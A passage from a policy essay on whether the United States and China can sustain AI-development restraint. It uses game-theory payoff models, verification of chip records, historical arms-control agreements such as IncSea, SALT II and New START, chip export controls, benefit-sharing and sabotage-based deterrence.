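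Preparation can go ahead abroad at the same time. In its response to the open letter, the think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical skill. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects research and policy in the near term to make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to security. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a precedent for testing methods jointly before relying on them.

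Sharing partial information can be dangerous. A state could show visitors two showcase data centres while training its best system in a third, and the visitors might leave reassured. Before any agreement exists, even honest disclosures about capability can make a close race worse. States should therefore start by sharing facts that will help inspectors later but reveal little to a rival about who is ahead, such as lists of large civilian sites, numbers of chips and methods of measurement.

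Once a state has a safe way to prove something, others can also learn from its refusal to do so. Economists have known since the early 1980s that buyers suspect a defect when a seller could cheaply prove that goods are sound but does not. A government that refused to let a rival confirm its chip count would raise the same suspicion, unless the rival thought the government had a good reason for secrecy. The methods of proof therefore have to be safe before anyone can draw conclusions from a refusal.

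Chip records are the most urgent because governments can't easily reconstruct them later. A factory can log its production cheaply today. Finding the same chips in five years, after they have been resold and perhaps smuggled, would take intelligence agencies and could easily fail.

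## What keeps cooperation going when relations worsen

Even if a rival has provably kept an agreement this year, it may break it next year after an election, a crisis over Taiwan or a breakthrough in one of its laboratories. No outside authority can make the United States or China keep an agreement, so each will keep it only while it expects to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

### When keeping a promise pays

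In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two states that care enough about the future can sustain restraint if each would respond to cheating by racing permanently. Suppose it takes a year to detect cheating, and let δ be the weight a state gives to next year compared with this one. Each year, a state gets 3 from mutual restraint, 4 from cheating while the other shows restraint, and 2 from a mutual race. Keeping the agreement is then worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ) in total. Cheating is worth 4 + 2δ ÷ (1 − δ), the value of one year of cheating followed by a permanent race. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. At δ = 0.9, for example, it is worth 30 and cheating is worth 22.

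Cooperation depends as much on how long governments expect the agreement to last as on how patient they are. If a government weights next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's but thinks there is an even chance each year that the agreement will collapse anyway, the weight falls to 0.45, and cheating becomes the better choice. Bad relations can therefore end cooperation simply because each side expects them to.

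Racing permanently after a violation is a harsher punishment than deterrence requires, and one false alarm could end the agreement. At δ = 0.9, a cheat would lose about 1.7 points from two years of racing followed by a return to restraint, compared with the 1 point it gained by cheating. In computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the winning program copied its opponent's last move, so it retaliated after every defection but cooperated again once its opponent did.

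All this assumes that a state can respond to cheating in later years. Suppose cheating has some chance of producing a decisive, permanent lead worth 4 a year. At δ = 0.9, cheating is worthwhile if that chance is above about 44%. If the lead is worth 10 a year, the threshold falls to about 11%. More patience hardly helps, because a government that cares about the distant future also values a permanent lead. Its rival, fearing permanent defeat, has a reason to cheat first.

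Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if a lead in AI did not allow one nation to dominate the others, the others could resist it together and perhaps catch up. Retaliation and a lasting agreement would then both still be possible.

### Agreements that survived bad years

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules to stop American and Soviet ships and aircraft from harassing one another. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the Americans complained of eight incidents involving a US ship that was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the US Navy's top officer considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A legal adviser objected that Moscow could call a postponement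 a breach, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The delegation went but skipped the lavish social programme, and its hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The reviews changed behaviour on both sides. In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them, and that the Americans had changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

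The agreement had a narrow subject, and neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident. Naval attachés handled complaints instead of diplomats, and the review meetings stayed out of the newspapers. An American diplomat quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute said a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and would be punished. The Institute adds that leaders today are more likely to hear of such an incident through social media, which makes quiet admissions harder. The AI incident channel could work much like these reviews. A limit on frontier AI would be harder to protect, because a navy gives up very little by behaving well at sea, while a state that stops training frontier models may lose its lead.

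SALT II, a 1979 US-Soviet treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers, lasted for years although it never took effect. Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments later pledged to keep to its terms, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*. Ronald Reagan thought it was a bad treaty, but in 1982 he decided not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

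That restraint ended in 1986. Reagan (1986), in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, accused Moscow of deploying a forbidden type of missile and encrypting the test data that the Americans used for verification. Moscow said the missile was a permitted upgrade. Reagan gave the Soviets several months to change course, and in November the United States exceeded the limit on bombers with cruise missiles. The collapse of this agreement did not end arms control, and a year later the two countries signed a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

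### How New START came apart

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 and survived Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before pausing them in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them.

In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended New START and said Russia would not resume it until the United States stopped supporting Ukraine (Bugos 2023, *Russia Suspends New START*). Russia stopped exchanging most data but said it would still observe the treaty's limits and announce missile launches, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. The limits could therefore stay in place after most of the checking had stopped, though the United States could no longer be as sure that Russia was complying.

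New START expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Washington wanted a broader deal that covered more types of Russian weapon and dealt with China's growing arsenal. China refused to join. It has just over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Six days after the treaty expired, Russia said it would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did.

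Putin's attempt to use the treaty to apply pressure over Ukraine ended most of the verification, but the limits lapsed partly because Washington worried about a third country. An agreement between the United States and China on AI would have the same weakness if another country, or a model that anyone could download, approached the frontier.

China has also dropped talks over an unrelated dispute. It met with the United States on nuclear arms control in November 2023, then declined to follow up because of American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The AI talks that began in Geneva six months later also ended after one round, apparently with less conflict. They lapsed after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, and neither government had much to lose because the delegations had announced no joint project.

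The present talks depend heavily on Trump and Xi Jinping. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as they were both in charge (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029. An agreement is more likely to outlast the leaders who made it if people at home gain from it and will defend it. American farmers have that kind of interest in the trade truce. For the AI dialogue, the nearest equivalent may be AI companies that would accept a slowdown if their competitors had to slow down too.

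### Do chip controls help or hurt?

American export controls on advanced chips are the clearest test of whether the United States and China can separate AI safety from their other disputes. American negotiators kept the controls out of the September talks, although Stanciuc says they are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to send the most advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Reuters reports that the Treasury, which leads the American side of the AI dialogue, wrote the rule with the National Security Council.

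China's commerce ministry said the US rule departed from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that four weeks earlier the ministry had objected to an American order that civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI products. Yet Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which Ng says he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power. Scott Bessent said afterwards that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military use of AI, according to AsiaOne.

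The AI talks survived the chip dispute, at least for a few days. But both leaders had other reasons to stay friendly. Their trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and in September a White House review was still holding up an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion, according to *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026). If Trump approves the package, Beijing may drop the AI talks as it dropped the nuclear ones.

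Critics argue that chip controls undermine trust by adding to Beijing's suspicion that Washington wants to keep China behind. A government that expects to lose access to chips whatever it does also has less reason to keep an agreement. And the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually reduce Washington's influence and leave outside inspectors with fewer foreign factories where they could track China's supply.

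Supporters reply that a secure lead makes cooperation safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a lead leaves time for safety work, and it also gives a country longer to detect cheating by its rival and respond. Harding, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, urges Trump to reject any deal that weakens the controls and doubts that China will respect guardrails that nobody can enforce or verify. In the earlier models, a wide gap can reduce the danger when rivals are not too hostile, which gives some support to the case for a lead. But in those models a state far behind may also gamble on unsafe development because it has little to lose.

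The disagreement is partly about what the controls are for. If they are meant to slow China down, the United States should keep them whatever China does, but if they are meant to win concessions, it must be willing to relax them in return for, say, inspections of Chinese data centres. By keeping them out of the talks, the United States slows China but wins no concessions. Analysts whom Harding quotes give the United States 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that is no longer short of computing power. After that, Beijing would have little reason to make concessions for American chips.

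### Benefits that a cheat would lose

Sharing the benefits of AI would give both states more to lose by cheating. In the numerical example, suppose shared medicines, chips or profits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 3.5 a year, and cheating ended the sharing. A state would then need a 72% chance of a permanent lead, rather than 44%, to make cheating worthwhile.

Belfield proposes a bargain modelled on nuclear energy, in which an international agency would both promote access to AI and monitor safety. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. Chips suit this kind of bargain because many steps in their supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under comparable export rules have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

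A shared benefit deters cheating only if the other side can take it away, but that possibility also makes governments hesitate to depend on it. Harding cites a July report that a deal to sell Boeing aircraft to China was collapsing because Beijing feared relying on support that Washington could later restrict. AI services that ran on American computers would raise the same fear. Dependence is easier to accept when it is mutual. The United States can withhold chips, for example, and China can withhold rare earths, which are metals that electronics makers need.

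Companies and smaller states would have to do much of the enforcing. Firms in Taiwan and the Netherlands make chips and chipmaking machines that neither superpower can easily replace, so the Taiwanese and Dutch governments could help cut off supplies to a state that broke an agreement. Other countries could undermine a limit by hosting data centres for companies that wanted to avoid it. The five countries in the November rule must already bear some of the burden of a dispute between two larger powers, and they would probably enforce an agreement more willingly if it gave them better access to AI.

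Smaller states can rarely save an agreement once a great power leaves it. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, European governments tried to preserve it, but they could not make up for the trade that Iran lost to American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019.

### Threatening to sabotage a dash for superintelligence

Some strategists would rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tried to dominate others by building superintelligence first would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres.

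Such a threat could deter a state even when no later punishment would. In the numerical example, a state with a 60% chance of a permanent lead would cheat. If its rival had a 50% chance of wrecking the project, the state's chance of a permanent lead would fall to 30%, and it would do better to keep the agreement. The threat also doesn't require trust or a shared fear of losing control of AI, since each state only has to fear the other's victory.

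Sabotage is a riskier deterrent than nuclear retaliation because a state has to act before its rival builds superintelligence, using an estimate of how close the rival is, rather than respond after an attack. Rendall and colleagues expect the two sides to judge the balance of power differently, because AI is hard to measure. They also warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had compromised its systems in a secret cyberattack. A state that discovered the attack might take it for the start of a war. The threat of sabotage would also encourage governments to hide their AI projects and spread them over many sites, which would make verification harder.

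Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing, think carefully designed deterrence may still be useful alongside cooperation. Threatening a milder penalty, such as suspending chip sales for two years, is more credible because carrying it out is less dangerous. But the threat would do little to deter a state that expected to win the race within those two years.

### Does trust have to come first?

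Cooperation may produce the trust and shared views that people consider its preconditions. American and Soviet naval officers had little reason to trust each other when their governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) recounts that they developed a rapport at the first annual review, partly because an American admiral had misled his Soviet counterpart into thinking him unusually honest. That review led to a protocol extending the agreement to merchant ships, and incidents fell substantially over the next decade. Governments likewise agreed to limit ozone-destroying gases before the science was settled. If cooperation usually works this way, governments that wait for trust before they cooperate may never start.

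Game theory also gives a reason to start small. In the earlier stag hunt, a state that thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will hold back does better to race, with an expected payoff of 1.4. Suppose the state first tries cooperating on something minor, with a negligible effect on its payoff. If the rival then repeats its trial move in the main game and the state matches it, the state's expected payoff is 1.8, from a 40% chance of getting 3 and a 60% chance of getting 1.

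That works only if the trial shows how the rival would behave when more was at stake. A state that planned to cheat later could easily behave well in a minor matter. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little that the states would not have done anyway. SALT II partly fits their argument. By Reagan's figures, it allowed each side 820 launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads, when the Americans had 550 and the Soviets about 600.

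Talks can also continue for years without results. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, but it has produced nothing tangible on arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised another dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said their declaration would not force countries to comply. An empty agreement can do harm if leaders treat it as a reason not to negotiate a substantive one.

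The historical cases are good evidence that cooperation can build trust and common methods of measurement, but much weaker evidence that it can remove a strong incentive to cheat. The Soviet Union, for example, prepared to break the nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958. It is also hard to tell how much an agreement itself helped. The American and Soviet navies signed one and later got on well, but both may have happened because the two navies already wanted fewer collisions.

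Building trust through small steps also takes time. The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two countries signed the agreement in 1972. At that pace, a limit on AI development could come too late if it had to wait for smaller agreements to build trust.
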